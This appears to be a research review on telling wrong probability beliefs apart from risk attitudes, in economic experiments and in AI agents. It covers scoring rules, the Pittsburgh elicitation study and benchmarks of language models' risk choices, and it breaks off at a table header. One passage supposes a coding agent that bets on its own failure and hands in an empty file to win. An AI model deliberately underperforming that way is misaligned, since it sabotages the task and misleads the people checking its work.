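# Telling wrong probability beliefs from risk preferences in AI agents' choices

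## Why a single choice cannot separate a wrong probability from a risk attitude

Decision theory explains a choice under uncertainty by how probable the agent thinks each outcome is and how much it values each outcome. An AI agent that turns down a bet with a positive expected payoff may have underestimated the chance of winning, or it may have judged the chance correctly and given extra weight to the possible loss. An observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell which explanation is right.

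Economists faced this problem when studying people, long before anyone tested language models. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) pointed out that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. He argued that researchers should measure people's probabilities instead of assuming them. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for developers of AI systems. For example, a medical agent may fail to ask a patient follow-up questions because it is overconfident about the diagnosis or because it treats every question as a burden on the user. The developer needs to know which before choosing a remedy.

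### The basic terms

We compare an agent's choices with the optimal policy, the rule for choosing that earns the highest expected score under the true probabilities. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6 and a bet on it wins or loses one point. Taking the bet earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so the optimal policy is to take it.

An agent's acting belief is the probability that best accounts for what it does. If it counts gains and losses equally and will bet on rain at even money but at no worse odds, it acts on a probability of 50%. Its reported belief is the probability it states when asked, say 70%. The two can differ, and Yamin and colleagues note that fine-tuning may lead a model to state distorted probabilities that do not govern its decisions. Neither term implies that a program has convictions. Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that it rains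 on about 70% of the days to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

A utility function gives the value of each outcome to an agent, as inferred from its choices. If an agent's utility is the square root of its money, a coin flip between 100 and nothing has an expected utility of half of 10, or 5. A sure 25 has the same utility, so 25 is the gamble's certainty equivalent. The agent is risk averse because this is less than the gamble's average payoff of 50.

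Risk aversion of this kind comes from a utility curve that flattens as wealth rises. The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt measured it by A(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w), the rate at which the curve's slope falls, divided by the slope. Rescaling the utility function changes neither the agent's choices nor this measure. For square-root utility, A(w) is 1/(2w), which is 0.005 at a wealth of 100 and 0.0005 at 1,000, so the agent is less averse to a given bet when it is richer.

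Risk attitude is how an agent trades expected payoff against spread or possible loss when its beliefs are held fixed. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give the example of a commuter. Driving to work offers even chances of gaining 100 points or losing 50. Cycling offers a 50% chance of gaining 100, a 25% chance of losing 10 and a 25% chance of losing 90. Both average a gain of 25 points, so a commuter who accepts these figures and still prefers to drive shows a risk attitude.

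Two more concepts come from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose. Loss aversion means weighting losses more heavily than equal gains. For example, an agent that counts each lost point twice refuses a fair coin flip to win or lose one point. Probability weighting means choosing as if a known probability were larger or smaller than it is. Someone may know that a lottery ticket wins once in a thousand draws but pay for it as if it won once in a hundred. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, but the distortion may begin before they choose. In *Dissecting Bayes*, a 2024 study, people estimated probabilities from samples of points, and their estimates already showed a pattern much like the one known from risky choice.

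The decision threshold is the lowest probability of success at which the agent takes the risky option. For an even-money bet, it is one half if the agent weighs losses and gains equally, and two thirds if it weighs losses twice as heavily as gains.

### The algebra of a refused bet

Let an agent with wealth w gain G if an event happens and lose L otherwise, and let p be its belief that the event will happen. It accepts when the expected utility of the bet exceeds the utility of standing pat:

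p × u(w+G) + (1−p) × u(w−L) > u(w)

Collecting the terms in p on one side and those in 1−p on the other gives a condition on the odds, p/(1−p). In logarithms it reads:

log(p/(1−p)) > log[(u(w) − u(w−L)) / (u(w+G) − u(w))]

The left side depends only on the agent's belief and the right side only on its utility, and the choice shows only which side is larger. If we multiply the agent's odds for every event by some number k, and the weight of all its losses by the same k, both sides rise by log k. Every choice of this form then stays the same, for any event and any stakes. Economists call this a lack of identification, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions allow more than one value of the quantity being estimated.

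In the earlier one-point bet on an event of true probability 0.6, a pessimistic agent believes the probability is 0.43 (exactly 3/7) and counts losses once. It refuses because its odds are 0.75, below the 1 that an even bet requires. A loss-averse agent correctly believes the probability is 0.6 but counts losses twice. It also refuses, because its odds are 1.5, below the 2 it requires (a probability of 0.67). These agents are exact counterparts, with k equal to 2. Other bets on the same event cannot tell them apart either, because both agents accept only when the gain is at least a third larger than the loss.

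Changing the size of the bet helps distinguish a wrong probability from one rival explanation, the curvature of utility. If an agent's Arrow–Pratt measure is a constant a, the right-hand side for an even bet of s points is a × s, so the threshold rises with the stake. An agent with a = 0.1 and a belief of 0.6 accepts the bet at one point and refuses it above about four. A wrong belief shifts the left-hand side by the same amount at every stake, and a fixed loss weight does the same to the right-hand side. Curvature is also a poor explanation for refusing small bets. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if curvature alone makes a person turn down, at every level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, that person must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. For small stakes, then, a wrong probability and a heavier weight on losses are the explanations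 that are hard to tell apart.

The same sum appears in perception research. In signal detection theory, an observer sorts noisy impressions into two categories by placing a cut-off, and the best log cut-off is the log of the prior odds plus the log of the payoff ratio. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) applies this to an experiment in which people told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for a correct "high" as for a correct "low". On a scale where zero is the midpoint between the tones and negative values favour "high", the best cut-off was −0.4. People without symptoms averaged −0.13, and people with anxiety or low mood averaged 0.05.

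Neither group favored the better-paid answer enough, but the cut-offs alone don't show why. By the same formula, someone would choose −0.13 if they believed low tones made up about 72% of trials, or if they knew the tones were equally common but valued the large reward at only 1.6 times the small one. Locke and Robinson list another possible explanation, that listeners overrate their own hearing and so rely less on the payoffs. They propose measuring each factor separately by asking people how often each tone came up, how well they think they did, and which of several lotteries they prefer.

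### Offering the opposite bet

A simple way to separate the pessimistic agent from the loss-averse one is to offer both a bet against the event. The pessimistic agent gives the event's failure a probability of 0.57, so it accepts an even bet against the event and loses 0.2 points on average. The loss-averse agent gives failure a probability of 0.4 but needs 0.67 to accept, so it refuses again. The test works because a factor k that raises the odds for an event lowers the odds against it, while a loss weight raises the probability an agent needs to accept a bet on either side.

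With enough offers, one can recover both the belief and the loss weight from two thresholds: the smallest gain per point risked at which the agent bets on the event, and the smallest at which it bets against it. If utility is otherwise linear, the square root of the thresholds' product is the loss weight, and the square root of their ratio, second over first, is the belief odds. For the loss-averse agent the thresholds are 1.33 and 3, which give a loss weight of 2 and odds of 1.5. A single pair of refusals shows that losses weigh heavily but doesn't determine the belief, because an agent with a belief of 0.43 and a loss weight of 2 would also refuse both bets.

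The method fails when the event is the agent's own success. Suppose a developer offers a coding agent a point if its program passes a test, and then, to check its belief, offers a point if the program fails. The agent can take the second offer and hand in an empty file. Its choice then depends on whether it values the point more than success, and hardly at all on its estimate of its own ability. The developer could wait until the program is final before making the offer, but an agent that expects the offer can write a failing program in advance.

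Decision theorists call it moral hazard when the bettor can influence the event. Many hold that moral hazard does not fit Leonard Savage's standard theory, which derives beliefs from bets. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, argues that the two need not conflict observationally or descriptively. The economist Jacques Drèze had gone further in 1961 by using the bettor's influence as evidence about beliefs. Neither argument solves the problem with the plain opposite bet, because the agent's effort still differs between the two offers.

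### When the event changes what the payoff is worth

So far a point has had the same value whether or not the event happens. Without that assumption, even the two-sided bet cannot separate a wrong belief from a preference. Suppose an agent correctly believes that the event has probability 0.6, weighs losses and gains equally, and values a point half as much if the event occurs. The points might be computing time, for example, and the event the completion of the task the agent needed it for. Betting on the event then has an expected gain of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and an expected loss of 0.4, so the agent refuses. Betting against it has an expected gain of 0.4 and an expected loss of 0.3, so the agent accepts. These are the same choices the pessimistic agent makes, although this agent's belief is correct.

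| Agent | Belief in the event | Value of a point | Smallest gain per point risked, betting on the event | Smallest gain per point risked, betting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.43 | Always the same | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Loss-averse | 0.60 | Double when lost | 1.33 | 3.00 |
| With a stake in the event | 0.60 | Half if the event happens | 1.33 | 0.75 |

This is state-dependent utility, where a "state" is one way the world may turn out. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, explains that even a complete record of an agent's choices among payoffs that depend on the state would fit any belief that gives every state a probability above zero. If we replace the agent's belief with another of this kind and multiply the utility in each state by the old probability divided by the new one, every expected utility stays the same, and so does every choice.

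Tsakas illustrates this with a woman whose husband is paralysed and who privately gives him a 10% chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it. An analyst who assumes that money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers will conclude that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. Her true belief fits her choice only if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when her husband is well. That ratio is extreme, but her choice doesn't rule it out. Paying her for an accurate forecast doesn't help, because that payment would also depend on whether he recovers.

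People often have a stake in the event when they judge themselves. For example, most drivers report that they are more skilled than the average driver. An earlier paper, *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021), distinguishes two explanations. Drivers may truly overrate themselves, or they may only exaggerate when asked. An insurer would care about the difference, since only the drivers who truly overrate themselves are likely to take more risks on the road.

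The later paper gets around this problem by adding a second uncertain fact in which the bettor has no stake of her own. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial in which a coin flip decides whether he gets the drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he took, so ordinary bets can measure how probable she finds the placebo in each case. If she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery from 10% to 30%, she should put the probability that he took the placebo at 25% if he recovers and at about 56% if he does not. Given the coin flip's even odds, those two answers together imply that she puts his chance of recovery without the drug at 10%. The method replaces one untestable assumption with another, that she has no stake in the coin flip, but the analyst can choose a second fact for which this assumption is plausible.

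Researchers disagree about how much must be added to a single choice to separate a wrong probability from a risk attitude. The prevailing view is that the problem can be solved only if the agent can influence the event. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, rejects that view and argues that the problem can be solved without such influence.

### Random error and inattention

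An agent may also refuse a good bet because it chooses imperfectly, rather than because of its beliefs or values. Yamin and colleagues model this possibility. In their model, the agent chooses the probability of taking each action to maximize expected utility minus a penalty, and the form of the penalty determines the kind of imperfection. One form gives the softmax rule, under which better actions are more likely but not certain. Other forms describe an agent for which attention takes effort, or one that tends to revert toward a default policy.

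In the one-point bet, an agent with the correct belief of 0.6 and no loss aversion would gain 0.2 points on average by accepting. Under a softmax rule with its scale set to one, it accepts 55% of the time and refuses 45%. If it also has a default of accepting only one bet in three, it refuses about 62% of the time. Its belief and values are the same in both cases, so a developer can conclude very little from one refusal.

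Repetition helps, and it is easy with language models because an experimenter can ask a model the same question many times in fresh conversations. Larger stakes also help. At ten points a side, the softmax agent without a default accepts 88% of the time. Inattention is harder to isolate, because an agent that skips the evidence and acts on the general frequency of the event will choose just as an agent with a false belief does. One could reasonably say that the inattentive agent has a false belief too.

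In Yamin and colleagues' model, utility may depend on the action and the true state, but not directly on the evidence the agent saw. If it could depend directly on the evidence, an analyst could explain any behaviour without referring to beliefs, by choosing a utility function that gives the highest value to whatever the agent did on that evidence.

### Why the cause matters, and how to find it

If the only aim is to predict choices among the same bets, any of the rival combinations of belief and utility will serve, because they all predict the same choices. Some theorists have therefore doubted that the distinction is worth the trouble. Tsakas replies with the example of an employer who will extend the paralysed man's contract only if the man's chance of recovery exceeds 80%. The employer would make a bad mistake if he inferred a 90% chance from the wife's insurance decision.

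The distinction also matters when repairing an agent. Better calibration moves the pessimistic agent's probability from 0.43 to 0.6, and it takes the bet. Calibration does not help the loss-averse agent, whose probability is already right. To make it accept, a developer must bring its loss weight below 1.5. Training that instead pushed its probability above 0.67 would also make it accept, but its probabilities would then be wrong for every other use. Lowering the pessimistic agent's loss weight to 0.7 would make it bet on the event, but it would also keep betting against the event. A false probability is a mistake about the world, whereas counting losses double is a fault only if the agent's operator wanted the highest average score.

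Researchers have added the missing information in five ways:

- State the probability. An agent that has been told 0.6 and still refuses is not misjudging the event, unless it disbelieves the figure, though it may be weighting a known probability.
- Ask for the probability, and compare the answer with the choice. This works only so far as the reported belief matches the acting belief.
- Vary the stakes while the event stays the same, so that the best threshold moves by a known amount and the belief should not move at all.
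- Fit a structured model to many choices, with one part for distorted beliefs and another for risk attitude. The separation is then only as good as the assumed form of each part, a limit that also troubles attempts to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour.
- Replace the agent's learned model with the true environment model, meaning the actual transition and reward probabilities of the task, and see whether the bad choice persists. This requires an agent whose model one can take out and exchange.

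## Paying people for honest probabilities: scoring rules in laboratory economics

When someone turns down a good bet, an economist can ask them how likely they thought they were to win. But they may answer carelessly, or give the answer that makes them look good. Economists therefore often pay for such reports, using a formula called a scoring rule that sets the payment based on the report and the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if people expect the highest score when they report exactly what they believe. This method assumes that the respondent wants the payment, which is doubtful for a language model that nobody pays.

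### The quadratic rule

The best-known proper rule is the quadratic rule. Glenn Brier introduced a version of it in 1950. A person reports a probability r that an event will happen. She receives 1 − (1−r)² if it happens and 1 − r² if it does not. For example, a report of 0.8 pays 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not.

If she believes the probability is p, her expected payment is:

p × [1 − (1−r)²] + (1−p) × [1 − r²] = 1 − p(1−p) − (r−p)²

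Only the last term depends on her report, and it lowers her expected payment unless r equals p, so a risk-neutral person does best by telling the truth. But a small lie costs her little. Someone who believes 0.8 and reports 0.7 loses 0.01 on average, or one cent if the highest payment is a dollar.

### How risk aversion changes the report

The proof counts only expected money. A risk-averse person also minds that a report of 0.8 leaves her with either 0.96 or 0.36, when a report of 0.5 would pay 0.75 for certain. Suppose she believes 0.8 and her utility is the square root of the payment. She then chooses r to maximize:

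0.8 × √(1 − (1−r)²) + 0.2 × √(1 − r²)

Her best report is about 0.74. It brings her two possible payments closer together, to 0.93 and 0.46, and lowers her expected payment by only 0.004. A risk-neutral person who believes the probability is 0.74 would report the same number. So an economist who asked for her probability to explain why she refused a bet still can't tell from her report whether she is cautious or holds a more moderate belief.

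Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, gives a general condition for the best report. The odds of the person's belief equal the odds of her report multiplied by a ratio. The ratio is the value to her of a little extra money if the event doesn't happen, divided by its value if the event does happen. In the example, the economist sees only the report's odds, which are 2.8. The ratio is 1.43, so the odds of her belief are 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8.

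Larger payments can make this worse. If the person's Arrow–Pratt measure is a constant θ, the log odds of her belief equal the log odds of her report r plus θ × (2r−1). With θ equal to 1 and a belief of 0.8, she reports 0.72. Multiplying all payments by ten lowers her report to 0.56, and dividing them by ten raises it to 0.79. As with bets, an economist can detect curved utility by changing the stakes.

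People in laboratories report probabilities too close to one half, and economists long took this as evidence of risk aversion. But Rabin's argument about small bets applies here too, because curved utility should hardly matter over a few dollars. Another possible explanation is loss aversion. If a person compares her payment with what she expected to receive, the lower of the two possible payments feels like a loss, and she can avoid that loss by reporting exactly one half.

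### Correcting the report afterwards

One remedy is to keep the quadratic rule and measure how each person distorts her reports. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, in *A Truth-Serum for Non-Bayesians*, published in 2009, do this with events whose probabilities are known:

1. Pay the person under the quadratic rule for reports on events with known probabilities, and record what she reports for each.
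2. Draw the curve that links the known probabilities to her reports.
3. Ask about an event whose probability nobody has given her, such as whether snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861, and use the curve backwards to find her belief.

If she reported 0.74 when she knew the probability was 0.8, a later report of 0.74 indicates a belief of 0.8. The economist does not need to know whether curved utility or probability weighting caused the distortion, because the curve captures the effect of both. *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* therefore extends scoring rules to people who do not maximize expected utility.

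The correction works less well for probabilities near one half. The 93 participants reported one half about 15% of the time, but would have done so only 5% of the time if their reports had been accurate. If someone reports one half for every known probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the same report on a new question shows only that her belief lies in that range. The method also assumes that people treat unknown probabilities as they treat known ones. Many people dislike betting when the odds are vague, so their corrected numbers may reflect that dislike as well as their beliefs.

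Andersen, Fountain, Harrison and Rutström (2014) instead estimate beliefs and risk attitudes together. Participants choose between lotteries with stated odds, which gives evidence about their utility functions, and also make reports under a scoring rule. The economists treat each report as a choice from a menu of bets and estimate the utility function and belief that best account for all the choices together. If a person's lottery choices fit square-root utility, her report of 0.74 implies a belief of 0.8. If her lottery choices show no risk aversion, the same report implies a belief of 0.74. An advantage of joint estimation is that the margin of error around her belief includes uncertainty about her risk attitude. A disadvantage is that the economist must assume a form for the utility function, and a wrong form gives a wrong belief.

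An economist who knows a person's utility function can adjust the payments to correct for it. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe the general method of paying the amount whose utility equals the quadratic score. For square-root utility this means squaring each payment, so a report of 0.8 pays 0.92 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. The person's utility is then 0.96 or 0.36, and the two-line proof holds again. But these payments are right only for someone with that utility function.

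Liu and Saona also ask which rules are proper for every degree of risk aversion at once, assuming that the Arrow–Pratt measure is constant. Except when a person reports complete certainty, such a rule can pay only a fixed higher amount if the outcome she called more likely occurs and a fixed lower amount if it does not. She therefore has no reason to report a belief of 0.6 differently from a belief of 0.9.

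They find a similar limit when an expert must pay to investigate before reporting. Suppose the economist caps the payments and wants the expert to find investigating worthwhile even when it costs as much as possible. One of the best rules then pays one way for any report above the expert's initial belief and another way for any report below it. The expert has a strong reason to find out which way the evidence points but gains nothing by reporting how strong it is.

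### Paying in chances of a fixed prize

Economists can get an exact probability from someone without knowing their risk attitude by paying them in chances of winning one fixed prize. The idea goes back to a 1961 paper by Cedric Smith. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, turned it into a method that many laboratories now use. The binarized rule keeps the quadratic formula but treats its result as the probability of winning the prize. If the prize is $8, someone who reports 0.8 has a 96% chance of winning it if the event happens and a 36% chance if it does not.

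The experimenter can do this by drawing one random number between 0 and 1. The person wins if her squared error is smaller than that number. If she reports 0.8 and the event happens, her squared error is 0.04, so she wins 96% of the time.

Curved utility no longer matters because only two amounts are possible, $8 and nothing. If the utility of nothing is zero, her expected utility is the utility of $8 multiplied by her overall chance of winning. Curvature can change the utility of $8, but her report affects only her chance of winning, which by the earlier proof is highest when she reports her belief. *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui's 2013 paper on a version of this rule, adds that it can work even for people who do not maximize expected utility. In their experiments, people's reports were closer to the true probabilities under this rule than under the quadratic rule.

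### Matching the event with a lottery

Lottery matching, which Edi Karni proposed in this form in 2009, also pays with a single prize:

1. The person reports a probability r.
2. The experimenter draws a random number x between 0 and 1.
3. If x is greater than r, she plays a lottery that wins the prize with probability x. Otherwise she wins the prize if the event happens.

Suppose she believes 0.8 but reports 0.7. When the draw falls between 0.7 and 0.8, she gets a lottery with an average winning chance of 75% instead of the 80% chance she gives the event. If she reports 0.9, draws between 0.8 and 0.9 leave her betting on the event when the lottery would have been better. Either mistake lowers her overall chance of winning by half a percentage point, which is half the penalty under the binarized rule.

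An older procedure asks people for a price instead of a probability. A person with square-root utility who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 would value a bet paying 100 on that event at only 64, and an economist who assumed risk neutrality would conclude that she believed the probability was 0.64. Kiefer shows that this error disappears if she compares the bet with a second random draw for the same prize instead of a sure sum, because she then only has to compare two chances of winning.

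### When the respondent cares about more than the prize

Both the binarized rule and lottery matching still assume that the prize is worth the same to the person whether or not the event happens. Tsakas offers a test of that assumption. Suppose a Democrat has reported, under the binarized rule, how likely her party's candidate is to win an election. The experimenter then offers her a choice between two coin flips. In the first, she receives either both the prize and a donation to the candidate's campaign, or neither. In the second, she receives either only the prize or only the donation.

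The donation makes victory slightly more likely. If she prefers to receive it together with the prize, the prize must be worth more to her when her candidate wins. She would then also have reported too high a probability of victory, since a high report gives her a better chance of the prize if her candidate wins. If she prefers the second coin flip, her report was too low. The test shows the direction of the error but not its size.

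People may also care about how they win. Under lottery matching, a higher report makes the prize more likely to depend on the event rather than on a lottery. When the event is the person's own success, she may overstate its probability so that the prize depends on her own performance. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli found that people reported beliefs about themselves that were 18% higher than their true beliefs for this reason, and they attribute at least 68% of what would normally count as overconfidence to motives other than money.

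### What people did when they saw the payments

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the binarized rule leads people to tell the truth. To be sure of the correct report, they told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability and asked them to report it back. In each of ten rounds, the computer chose a red or a blue urn, with a stated chance of red of 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. The prize was $8, and all participants read that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning it.

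About 60 people took part in each version of the experiment, and the versions differed only in what else participants learned about the payments. In one version, the screen showed participants their chance of winning with either urn for any report they considered. Another added a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. A third gave no payment figures. Danz and colleagues counted a report as false if it differed from the stated probability.

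| What participants knew about the payments | False reports | False reports when the chance was not 50% | Reports moved toward 50% when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the figures | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| All the figures, with a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| That accuracy pays best, and how the random draws work | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |

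Participants who saw the figures gave about twice as many false reports as those who did not. The errors averaged 17 percentage points. Confusion about the task cannot explain the difference, because the task was the same in every version. Danz and colleagues estimate that misunderstanding the overall chance of winning, which the calculator was meant to correct, accounts for roughly a quarter of the false reports in the first version when the chance was not 50%.

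The payment rule may be another reason. When the chance of red is 80%, lowering a report from 80% to 70% reduces the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. The 15-point gain looks better than the 5-point loss, but red is four times as likely, so the change lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning with either urn.

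In a fifth version, participants began without the figures and learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. This is good evidence that learning about the payments made reports less accurate, but weaker evidence that it moved them toward one half. When the chance was not 50%, 27.5% of the reports in the last two rounds had moved toward the nearer extreme and only 8.7% toward one half.

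The later *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the bias toward the middle by reanalysing the original data. This supports the calculations but does not show that new participants would behave the same way.

These results also cast doubt on the older risk-aversion explanation. The binarized rule should remove the effect of curved utility, and participants who were more risk averse in separate lottery choices were no more likely to give false reports. Danz and colleagues ran a similar comparison for the quadratic rule. When the chance was not 50%, participants who saw the payments gave false reports 39.2% of the time, compared with 25.6% for those who did not. Measured risk attitudes did not predict the errors here either, so correcting all these reports for risk aversion would address the wrong cause.

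### A rule that works in theory and fails in practice

A rule is incentive compatible in theory if truthful reporting is best for the kind of person the theory describes. Danz and colleagues argue that it should also be incentive compatible in behaviour, and propose two minimum requirements. Learning about the payments should make reports more truthful, and most people should pick the payment that is best in theory when they choose among the payments directly.

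The binarized rule also fails the second requirement. In a separate test, 162 people chose among 11 pairs of winning chances, with no mention of reporting a belief. They knew how likely each chance in a pair was to count. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the probability was 20%, about half chose a pair that corresponded to reporting a probability closer to 50%. So the problem lies in how people respond to the payments.

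Earlier experiments had generally found that people report more accurately when paid under such rules. But in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule and a form of lottery matching with unpaid reports in an online experiment, and found that the more complex methods did not always produce better data.

### When a biased report leads to the wrong explanation

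Danz and colleagues then showed that biased reports can lead an economist to confuse beliefs with preferences. They repeated a 2007 experiment by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund in which people added numbers and chose between a fixed payment for each correct answer and a tournament that paid only the winner. More men than women chose the tournament. Women might avoid it because they think they are less likely to win, or because they dislike competing. The economists asked participants how likely they were to come first, to distinguish between these explanations.

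Among the 74 participants who did not see the binarized payments, men estimated their probability of winning at 15 percentage points higher than women with similar performance did. Women were 26 points less likely to enter the tournament. This gap fell to 15 points once the economists accounted for confidence, so women's lower confidence seemed to explain part of it.

Among the 68 participants who saw the payments, the difference in confidence was only 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, because men's reports had moved toward the middle. Taking confidence into account barely changed the entry gap, which went from 36 points to 38. An economist with only these data would attribute the whole gap to a preference and none of it to beliefs. The groups were small and the estimates are imprecise, but the first group's results agree with those of the original experiment.

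One response is to hide the figures and tell people only that accuracy pays best. This produced the most accurate reports in the Pittsburgh experiment, but Danz and colleagues are uneasy about incentives that work only when people don't see them. They suggest asking simpler questions with clearer payments. If a theory predicts that someone will act when her belief exceeds 30%, the economist needs to know only whether it does. He can let her choose between a prize if the event happens and a 30% chance of the same prize. Her choice may be more useful for studying a decision threshold than an unreliable exact probability.

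### When the bet and the report affect each other

Anyone comparing a person's choice with her reported belief must collect both, and paying for both can change each of them. The risk-averse person above, who believes 0.8, reports 0.74 under the quadratic rule. If she also holds a bet that pays 1 when the event happens, she reports 0.68, because a lower report pays her more if she loses the bet. If the bet pays 1 when the event does not happen, she reports 0.82. Her belief is 0.8 in all three cases, but she seems less confident in the event when she has bet on it.

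Economists call this hedging. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, cite an experiment by Blanco, Engelmann, Koch and Normann in which people hedged in some games when they had the opportunity. The usual solution is to pay for either the bet or the report, chosen at random. Because the person never receives both payments, she cannot use one to insure against a bad result on the other.

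Random payment does not solve the problem when the report concerns the person's own performance. Suppose she thinks that three answers to a test question have a 40%, 30% and 30% chance of being right, and that a fourth is certainly wrong. A correct answer pays 1, her reported probability of being right pays up to 2 under the quadratic rule, and a coin flip decides which of the two she is paid for. If she gives her best answer and reports 0.4, her expected payment is 0.96. If she deliberately gives the wrong answer and reports 0, it is 1. The coding agent that hands in an empty file after betting on its own failure has the same incentive.

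Lottery matching removes that incentive because the prize can come only from a correct answer or from the lottery. With a prize of 2, her best answer earns 0.78 on average and the deliberate mistake earns 0.50.

Pęski and Stewart work out when an economist can pay for a truthful report without changing the original choice. He always can if he asks what payoff the person expects from her choice, or how far that payoff falls short of the best possible one. In the example, the chance of being right is also the expected payoff, so he can safely ask for it. But asking for the chance that her score on a whole test will exceed some cut-off is unsafe, because she might improve that chance by choosing answers that are likely to be right together, even if another answer to one of the questions is more likely to be right on its own. Many experiments on overconfidence have asked unsafe questions like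 this. Niederle and Vesterlund's original experiment paid people for correctly guessing their own rank, so someone who expected to lose could do badly on purpose and collect the bonus for guessing last place.

Asking for a belief can also change a choice by making people think about the problem differently. Rutström and Wilcox found in 2009 that paying people to report their beliefs about an opponent changed how they played a repeated game. Pęski and Stewart suggest that the cause may have been cognitive rather than distorted incentives. A better payment formula would not prevent such an effect. An economist can ask for the belief after the choice, without warning, but participants in a repeated experiment soon learn to expect the question. With a language model, a researcher can ask for the choice and the probability in separate conversations.

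## Gambles for tokens, computing power and money: what an incentive means for an AI model

The economists in Pittsburgh could promise a student $8 and pay it, but a researcher testing a language model has no obvious prize to offer. One way around this is to tell the model the odds, so it doesn't have to estimate them, and study only its choices. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) do this with nine models, using a benchmark from the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

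In a typical question, the model chooses between a sure amount of tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing. The tokens are imaginary points, not the pieces of text that language models process. The sure amount ranges from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one, and the researchers asked the model each question 50 times. They fit a curve to the answers, and the model's certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the curve shows it choosing the gamble half the time.

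The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but a risk-neutral model will usually get a certainty equivalent of 9.5. It gambles when the sure amount is 9. If it takes the sure amount at 10, where the two options are tied, the curve crosses halfway between 9 and 10. A risk-neutral model that gambles at 10 gets 10.5, so any certainty equivalent from 9.5 to 10.5 is compatible with choosing by the average.

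Even when the odds are stated, a wrong belief about them could still explain a model's choice. A model that acted as if its chance of winning were 40% would value the gamble at 8 tokens, and so would a cautious model that accepted the stated 50%. But a model has little reason to doubt a coin flip in an invented game. A 50% gamble is also a poor test of probability weighting, which matters most for very small and very large probabilities.

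### Newer GPT models follow the average

Mikaelson and colleagues ran the token gamble on fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The trend was less regular in the smaller models. The mini version rose from 7.23 in GPT-4 to 10.02 in GPT-4.1, and the nano version fell from 8.97 in GPT-4 to 7.06 in GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of the risk-neutral value.

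The older models may have been more cautious, or they may have been worse at working out the average. Some evidence suggests the problem was arithmetic. Early models came closer to risk-neutral when they could reason in writing before answering and when they saw all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

A larger analysis suggests instead that most models worked out the expected value and then chose against it because of something in the scenario. The researchers collected 13,538 replies in which older and newer models from seven families had chosen against the expected value, mostly in realistic scenarios, and had two other models classify the reasoning. Most of the models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies, and it was rarely wrong. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 at 62%, GPT-4o at 52% and Llama 3.3 at 31%, so those models may have failed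 to calculate it. Newer models discussed the scenario less. Among GPT replies that followed the expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% to 93% between generations. This evidence depends on written reasoning, which may not reflect how a model reached its choice.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, and every model was risk averse rather than neutral. The experiment's design may partly explain the difference. The models had to give an immediate one-token answer, with no room for a calculation, and the questions were about investments. In the Rethink Priorities benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk averse when choosing a fund for a teachers' pension, although they were close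 to neutral almost everywhere else.

Buchanan and Foster also found that moving an option to a different place in the menu could change the value a model assigned to it, and that they could fine-tune an open model to a risk attitude chosen in advance. A model's caution in a gamble may therefore come from its training or from the layout of the question, and a single number for its risk attitude may not show either influence.

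### Caution grows with the stakes

The researchers next raised the average value of the gamble from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half its average or one and a half times its average, and the prompt stated the average. Llama 4 Maverick and the small Qwen3-8B stayed within 4% of neutral throughout. The four frontier models became more cautious:

| Model | Discount on the gamble's average at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
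|---|---|---|
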